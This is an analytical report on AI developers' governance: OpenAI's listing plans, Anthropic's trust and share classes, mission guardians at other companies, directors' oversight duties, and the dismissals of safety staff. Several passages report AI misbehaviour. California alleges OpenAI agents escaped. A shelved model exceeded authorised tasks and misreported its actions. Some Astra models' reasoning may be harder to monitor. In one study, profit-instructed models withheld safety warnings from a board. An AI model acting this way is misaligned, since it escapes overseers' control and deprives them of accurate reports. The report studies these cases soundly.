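When OpenAI filed its first papers for a listing in June 2026, it said it might wait because some things would be easier to do as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing work on safety and alignment and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

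Demand for its shares may be another reason for OpenAI to delay its listing. By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

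A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because OpenAI can't weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent and notice to California. Shareholders could sue over the balancing duty more easily after a listing, but they would have little basis to complain that a delay for safety had cost them money, because the certificate requires directors to ignore that cost. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contract would also survive a listing.

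Aguilar and Bracy see a danger for investors, who would be buying into a company with obligations its competitors don't have. They asked the federal securities regulator to delay the share sale until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks. A public market would have a clear advantage for the Foundation, which could gradually sell its ordinary shares and fund its grants from other investments. The Foundation would then depend less on OpenAI's growth but keep the power to choose the board.

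## Anthropic's trust and earlier companies with mission guardians

Two attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic has always been a business, so its founders had to design their own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but choose most of its directors. They are mission guardians, meaning people whom investors did not choose and who may override investors to protect the company's stated mission.

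Investors bought shares anyway. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. This was more than the $81 billion first reported because the banks handling the sale took up an option on 147 million extra shares.

### Five classes of shares

The public could buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of shares. Anthropic describes all five in its October prospectus:

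| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including for directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
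| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's majority and the founders' 50.1% belong to separate votes. The trust chooses four of the seven directors without needing anybody else's votes. With their share, the founders decide the other three seats and almost everything else that shareholders vote on.

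The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei held about 2% in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve the new class. By October each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, which together made up roughly a tenth of the company.

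Because the votes no longer depend on that stake, the founders can give it away and stay in control. Lichtenberg notes that each has pledged to donate 80%. At the offering price, a founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, the founder would lose $1 billion on paper, but only $200 million after keeping the pledge. The pledge therefore weakens the financial reason to rush, though $200 million is still a lot of money.

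If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they supply computing power that it would struggle to replace. Microsoft also had no vote on Altman's return to OpenAI.

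### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. The trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, and its trustees must make sure the company balances the three interests of a public benefit corporation. The trust is private rather than charitable, so state attorneys general probably have no role in it like the one those of California and Delaware have at OpenAI.

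The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in 2024. The three newer trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

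Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees mainly pick directors, so they don't need to evaluate models themselves. But they do need to recognize when those directors have accepted a weak explanation from management, which is harder without a specialist.

The trust also receives advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst loops, gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation: handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring most of the company's shares. This notice does not let the trustees veto a decision, and they would have to act through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

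### A majority with an empty seat

During 2024 the trust gained the right to fill one, then two, then three of the board's five seats, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust's share rose to four.

The trust has not always used this right. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other board members were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

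The certificate then in force gave the chief executive the tie-breaking vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months, Dario Amodei could have won a vote even if every director the trust had chosen opposed him. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the empty seat.

### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model and somebody wants to delay its release for three months of tests. The trustees can't order the delay because, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave such decisions to the board. Management would therefore decide unless the board intervened, which ordinary corporate law allows.

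| Who wants the delay | Who opposes it | What would probably happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees | Founders | If all four seats are filled and the trust's directors agree with the trustees, the board orders the delay by four votes to three. |
| Founders | Trustees | Management waits. The trust's directors could order the release or replace the chief executive. |
| Trustees and founders | Outside shareholders | The model waits. Shareholders can sell, or sue with little chance of winning. |
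| Staff | Trustees and founders | The model comes out. Staff can object or resign. |
| Outside shareholders | Trustees and founders | The model comes out. |

The trust matters most in the first of these disputes. To intervene, the trustees would have to hear about the danger in time, but the examples of advance notice in loops don't include an ordinary release. They would then have to persuade the directors they had appointed, who owe duties to the company and might honestly disagree with them. If that failed, the trust could replace those directors, but doing so would take time and attract attention.

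Even a successful order might not last. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Neither group can do so alone, so determined employees could protect the trustees from the founders.

Anthropic's staff also own shares in the company, which makes them superstakeholders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the company's board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees can help defeat the trust by voting their shares, which is much easier than resigning.

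### How the kill switch changed

A kill switch is a rule that lets a supermajority of shareholders remove the mission guardians or end their powers. Anthropic included one from the beginning and called it a "failsafe", explaining in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that few such designs work on the first try. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, says that the failsafe protects shareholders from the trustees and that the majority it requires will grow over time.

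An early version of the company's founding document, reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, offered two routes. One required separate majorities of the founders' voting shares, the earliest preferred shares, and the other voting preferred shares. The other required 75% of all votes, excluding the trust's. The requirements were to become stricter a year after the trust reached full power.

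By October 2026 the certificate no longer provided a way to bypass the trustees. According to loops, converting the trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent. Any power to remove the trust without that consent would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing then gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote, so outside shareholders can't assemble a supermajority of that vote without them. If the old 75% rule still applied, all the outside shareholders voting together would reach only 49.9%, and the founders would need about half of the Class A votes to reach 75%. Mowshowitz describes a different second group, the employees, who presumably take part through the limited votes attached to Class E shares.

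This means the people who bought shares in November did not get the protection that earlier investors had. Insiders now hold the switch. They may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they are also the people most likely to conflict with the trustees, since the founders run the company and its employees build the models. How well the trust can resist them depends on how large a staff vote the rules require and whether staff can vote without pressure from their managers.

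The trust will still elect most of the board after the founders' special share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Outside shareholders would need several years to replace even the directors the trust doesn't choose.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust would lose its Class T share. If the share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. But those rules let a board favour profit in most cases, so they would be a poor replacement for trustees who can remove the board.

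### Too little or too much

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little, giving way to the investors and superstakeholders the company depends on when the mission becomes expensive. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that this can happen but think people have overlooked the danger that guardians will do too much.

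Investors can replace directors who waste their money and reward those who increase the value of the shares. They have no power to replace guardians like these, and a company can't easily pay guardians for results, because there is no accepted measure of how much a decision benefits humanity. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". These guardians can pursue a mistaken idea of the mission for a long time before anybody stops them.

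The worst outcome is what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They find it at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023. They believe Anthropic's kill switch may explain why the company has avoided it.

A kill switch reduces the risk that guardians do too much but raises the risk that they do too little. Suppose guardians order a delay that costs investors $200 million. If the guardians are right, the delay spares outsiders $1 billion of harm. If they are wrong, it leaves outsiders $300 million worse off, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the company's customers. Including the investors' $200 million, cancelling a good order costs society $800 million and cancelling a bad one saves it $500 million. Society would therefore gain from investors cancelling every order only if the guardians were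 wrong more than 62% of the time.

Investors who care only about money would cancel every order, because each costs them $200 million whether or not the guardians are right. The supermajority requirement helps, since it makes investors less likely to bother cancelling orders that cost them little. But they would have the most reason to cancel an order to stop a very dangerous and very profitable model.

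Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can't remove. But they think guardians at one or two AI companies will achieve little, because rivals without guardians will take whatever business those companies give up. Gan's race model gave a similar result for a company that slows down alone.

### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. To get the deal, it agreed to let Ben & Jerry's keep its own board. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, controlled that board and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

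The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, believed the sales conflicted with the brand's social mission.

Customers organized boycotts, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). An activist investor bought a stake in Unilever, and the company's chief executive later resigned. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

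The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, so Ben & Jerry's could no longer stop the sales by refusing to renew the licence. The directors sued Unilever, and further lawsuits followed. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company so that decisions by the Ben & Jerry's board could no longer hurt the rest of its business.

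The outcome of the ice cream dispute for the mission is clearer than its cost to investors. The state funds sold shares worth less than 1% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought them. Unilever also faced rising costs in 2021, and its shares dropped in January 2022 after investors learned of its failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. The market value it lost over the period is therefore a poor measure of what the dispute cost.

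The directors left their cause worse off than if they had kept their veto and negotiated, but perhaps not much worse off than if the board had never existed, because Unilever would probably have renewed the licence anyway.

Fried told Fortune that the arrangement was "ill-considered" and that he had assumed nobody would copy it. (He discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.) But the board worked for two decades before it failed, and Fried and Reiter have only one other case of guardians whom investors couldn't remove. That case, OpenAI, fits less well, since the directors fired Altman mainly because they didn't trust him. Two companies can show that double trouble is possible, but they are too few to establish how common it is.

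Governments may also punish a company for taking a stand on principle, a risk that the comparison leaves out and that has little to do with guardians. They punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its last two restrictions for the Pentagon, much as they punished Ben & Jerry's for its decision. But the refusal came from Anthropic's chief executive, so removing the trust would not have prevented it.

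### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Charitable bodies control some very successful companies without fights of this kind. Fried and Reiter discuss the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, both of which have outside investors. They argue that these companies avoid severe conflict because the controlling body's mission fits well with making a profit.

Hershey's controlling trust supports a school for children from poor families. It has more to spend on the school when the company earns more, so the trustees and the other shareholders want nearly the same thing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds scientific research from its returns, and its purposes include giving the company a stable base. In October 2025 it wanted a faster response to competition in weight-loss drugs and used its large majority of the votes to replace much of Novo Nordisk's board, a move most investors would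 recognize as ordinary pressure for better results.

Anthropic's trustees may have to ask investors to give up profit for the sake of people outside the company, which Hershey's trustees rarely need to do. Hershey's success is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic's trust would handle a dangerous model. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia are also weak evidence because, although mission-driven bodies control them, they have no outside investors to disappoint.

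Conflict can also come from outside, as it did at Hershey in 2002. The company's trust tried to sell it, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Local people feared for their jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trust abandoned the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share price movements that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including around $850 million for the trust, whose purpose was to help children. An official charged with protecting a charity can put local voters first, which is also a risk at OpenAI.

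### What foundation ownership does to performance

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In 2004, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those with foundation owners performed at least as well as the others. This may reassure investors who worry that managers become lazy when a company has no normal owner.

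Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. These traits could help a developer that needs to ignore a rival's head start, but they could also protect a bad chief executive.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared the foundations with one another and found that companies were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example because different people ran the two. This supports Anthropic's design over OpenAI's, since none of Anthropic's trustees in October sat on its board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. But the finding is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be more willing to keep the two boards separate.

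All of this research measures the health of the business. It gives investors some reason to accept an owner who doesn't seek profit, but it doesn't show whether such an owner would protect outsiders, because most of these foundations do best when their companies do.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted something like Anthropic's trust but asked for it too late. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never disclosed the board's members.

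The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have kept Google's funding but limited Google's control. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, senior people at DeepMind argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI, and considered legal structures that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI teams.

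DeepMind had little bargaining power. Google already owned all of it, and Google's parent company had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Its researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but there is no public sign that they tried.

Timing seems to explain much of the difference between these companies. Ben & Jerry's founders got their independent board as a condition of the sale, when Unilever still needed their agreement. Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into its investment documents in 2021, before outsiders had invested enormous sums that they would want to protect. Anyone who invested afterwards knew the terms. DeepMind tried to take control from its owner after it had already been sold.

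### The case for the trust and the case against it

Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to externalities, which it thinks AI may create on an unprecedented scale. A public benefit charter lets directors consider people outside the company but gives them no incentive to do so. The trust is supposed to provide that incentive, because directors who ignore the public can lose their seats.

Anthropic wants the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and doesn't expect them to interfere with ordinary business. For example, it wants them to ensure that managers have reasons to test for catastrophic risks instead of always trying to be first. This is a fair answer to the objection that the trust has done little in public, because a body that exists for rare emergencies should be quiet most of the time.

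The trust's quietness also makes it hard to judge, since a useless body would be quiet too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately see that the trust has no real power. Anthropic could have answered this by publishing the agreement. The post adds that even good rules might fail in practice, because the trust has to act against people with huge sums at stake.

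Some of the evidence since then favours the trust. It has appointed several directors, the number of board seats it fills has grown as Anthropic promised, and it kept its right to elect a majority when the company listed. Zachary Robinson, one of the first trustees, said when he left that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. He had seen far more than outside critics had, but Anthropic published his remarks in its own announcement, where few people would criticise the company.

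The empty seats, however, suggest that the trustees did not mean to use their majority. If they had, they would have had a strong reason to keep it, yet they let it lapse for months while Anthropic prepared the largest share sale in history. They may just have been careful about whom they chose. Still, they would not have had the votes to overrule management in an emergency during those months.

Frazier called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped select the first trustees. That could keep the trust committed to the mission or make it too loyal to the founders, and it may not be clear which until the founders' wishes conflict with the mission.

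### What the listing tested

Investors were already used to companies whose founders outvote them, such as Meta. At Anthropic, people with no financial stake in the company choose most of the board, yet its share sale raised more than any company had before. A developer whose products are in as much demand as Claude can no longer argue that such guardians would keep it from raising money.

The sale doesn't show what investors think of the trust, because buyers with very different views of it would have paid the same $83. Some may value its promise of caution. Others may have bought because they expect the trustees never to interfere, or because the founders and staff can overrule them. These differences will become visible only when the trust does something expensive, and there is no public record of it removing a director or forcing a delay.

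The listing also changes what staff have at stake. OpenAI's employees revolted just before a share sale many had been waiting for. Employees of a listed company can sell gradually once any restrictions on early sales expire, and those who have sold have less to lose from a delay. But only about one share in sixteen was sold in November, and employees who still hold shares can now see every day what caution costs them. The larger test of their loyalty to the trust will come when a safety decision threatens the value of the remaining shares.

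## Safety committees, staff dissent and what reaches the board

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a dangerous model only if somebody tells them about it in time. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, a rule that Not For Private Gain describes as the most important concession the attorneys general won. But the rule doesn't help if the directors never hear of a danger. Testers several levels below the board are usually the first to see one, and their warning has to pass through managers whose plans it would disrupt.

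### From the tester to the board

At OpenAI, a warning about a new model passes up through the people listed below. Their powers come mainly from the company's agreement with California and the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities.

| Who | What they can do about a release |
| --- | --- |
| Tester | Report the problem |
| Safety team | Fail the model on the company's tests and ask for more time |
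| Safety Advisory Group (senior safety staff) | Recommend a delay or more safeguards |
| Chief executive, or a deputy | Approve, delay or cancel the release |
| Safety and Security Committee | Demand more safeguards or halt the release |
| Board | Reverse the chief executive's decision or replace the chief executive |

Only the last three can delay a release on their own authority, and they rarely see the raw test results. If a serious warning has to pass through four people, each of whom passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the board only 41% of the time, even though nobody was especially careless. If the tester can also write directly to the committee, and that route works half the time, the chance rises to about 70%.

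A direct route from staff to the board matters most when the chief executive is the obstacle. In 2023, OpenAI's directors thought they could not rely on what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them, including about a safety review. Other companies also send warnings through the chief executive. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, describes Microsoft's system, in which staff have submitted more than 900 sensitive uses of AI for internal review. A council of executives oversees these reviews and reports to a board committee through the chief executive. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer decided whether a more dangerous model was ready, but had to share their decision with the board and the trust before releasing the model.

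### The duty to look for trouble

Under Delaware law, directors can't escape responsibility by avoiding bad news. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court explained that directors breach this duty of oversight if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

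For years, shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company almost never got far. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee or regular time to discuss food safety, and its minutes did not mention the tests. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and the directors themselves had to try to monitor it.

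Model safety is central to an AI developer's business, and the duty to monitor it exposes directors to a greater risk of personal liability than a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. Failing to monitor is disloyalty, so the company's certificate can't excuse directors from paying damages for it. Since *In re McDonald's* (2023), officers have owed this duty too, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. An executive who buries a safety team's warning could therefore be personally liable.

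But the duty requires directors to try to find out about problems and puts few limits on what they do next. A board that hears the warning, discusses it and releases the model anyway has probably complied. OpenAI has a safety committee, so a shareholder would have to show that its directors knew of warning signs and ignored them. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, but a failure by staff would not by itself show that directors knew of those signs.

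The duty also protects the company, and usually only shareholders can enforce it. If a model injures outsiders without costing the developer anything, shareholders have no loss to recover. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* suggests that lawsuits by injured users could narrow this gap. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenager, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Those sums are tiny for such companies, but a board that expects many similar verdicts can hardly treat user safety as minor. The argument doesn't apply to xAI in the same way, because its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation and Delaware's rules don't bind its directors.

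### When managers overrule the safety team

Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, allege that its safety team asked for more time to test GPT-4o, the model he used, and that managers refused because they wanted to launch before a competitor. If that is true, the request reached people who could have delayed the release, and they chose not to.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only closed the account because the threat did not meet their standard of "credible and imminent". In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and victims have filed seven lawsuits. The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but at the time the case may have looked like many others,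 and reporting every violent conversation to the police would expose many harmless people. Whether the standard was reasonable depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI had flagged and what their owners did afterwards.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

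*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the task a user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent that fails both might delete files it had no permission to touch and then leave this out of its report.

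The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a valuable product at a company in a close race. But OpenAI may not have acted against its commercial interests. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides that it did so. OpenAI was also under investigation for what its agents had done in July, so another incident could have been very expensive. The delay was also short. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A model that served OpenAI's customers perfectly but endangered everybody else would be a better test of the company's restraint.

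In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but objected that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI chose the tests and set the passing score, and it could have lowered that score without breaking a promise to anyone outside the company. There is no public account of whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in the decision or was only told the result.

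### The dismissals of October 2026

Days later, OpenAI dismissed three of the safety staff who did this kind of work, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Jasmine Wang helped lead the team that wrote safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

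OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

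The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two internal advisory bodies, which they made public on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each describes a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
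- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

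They also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about Astra models whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on the problem. They had not known about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, since OpenAI had never asked them about it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

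Both sides could be partly right. The three say they followed the company's norms at the time, but they could still have broken a written policy that everybody ignored. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish without exposing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit. But it is asking the public to trust an investigation whose evidence nobody outside the company has seen. The most useful evidence would be the policies in force that summer and how OpenAI treated people outside the safety teams who had done similar things.

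Colleagues can become more careful without knowing who is right. If they think a long call with an outside evaluator might get them fired, they will make shorter calls. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Clear rules would help whoever is right, because they would protect honest staff and make a real violation easier to prove.

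### Departures and exit agreements in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Mowshowitz (2024) summarizes Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and stresses that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about weak security and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this, and later searched his communications and fired him for leaking. According to him, the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and sharing it was normal practice at OpenAI. OpenAI later said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

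In May the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever left on publicly friendly terms, and Altman called him "a guiding light of our field" in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Exodus*. Leike, however, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Few others said so much, and Vox soon reported one reason. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement secret. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign even though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

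Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises. It later published a policy on raising concerns and opened a hotline for anonymous reports. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

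These changes seem to have had some effect. Korbak and colleagues wrote that before the firings, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI had encouraged them to consult outside experts. About a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak and colleagues criticized it in public, which could have cost them their shares under the old terms. But a right to speak after leaving doesn't protect employees who want to criticize the company and keep their jobs.

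### What staff need in order to object

Suppose a researcher has $3 million of vested shares and another $2 million that will vest over the next few years. They think a public warning would lower the share price by 2% and carry a 30% chance of dismissal, which would forfeit their unvested shares. The risk of dismissal costs them $600,000 on average, while the lower price costs at most $100,000. Staff with equity therefore have much more to lose from being fired for speaking than from caution hurting the company. A developer could remove most of the expected loss by letting shares continue to vest when it dismisses someone who recently reported a danger, unless an independent investigator finds serious misconduct.

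Confidentiality terms are harder to fix because some of the secrets are dangerous. A researcher who published a working method for breaking into hospitals to warn people would do more harm than good. Companies also need to be able to dismiss people who leak. The solution is to name people outside management whom employees may tell everything. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, most from OpenAI, proposed something close to this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. Whistleblower statutes can back such a right, but a company can also grant it by contract.

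Dissenting staff can resign instead. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, which suggests that they, at least, did not expect to lose their jobs over it. A resignation like this gets more attention than a memo, but the company loses someone who could have noticed the next problem. Resigning also works best for general warnings, since the details of a particular model are usually confidential.

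If every uneasy tester writes to the safety committee, its members may miss an important report among hundreds of others. Somebody has to sort the reports, and companies increasingly use AI systems for this kind of work.

### When an AI system decides what directors see

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested how business instructions affect whether language models pass warnings to a board. Each model acted as an assistant to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. It read one report with an ambiguous warning and decided, among other things, whether the board should see it. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board.

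One set of instructions gave the models only a job description and the company's policies. A second added that their main objective was to maximize profitability, and that they should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. A third gave the same objective and spelled out the costs of both mistakes. The experiment tested every combination of eight models, three reports and the three sets of instructions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

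The profit objective made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation and let the matter drop, and reduced the share of trials in which they recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes raised that share only to 66.0%. The models mentioned the danger in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time, but with the profit objective they were more likely to use financial arguments to dismiss it and less likely to argue that investigating now would be cheaper than a disaster later.

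The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss the warnings, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut its shift from about 20 points to 3. All eight models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the average is weak evidence of how a current system would behave.

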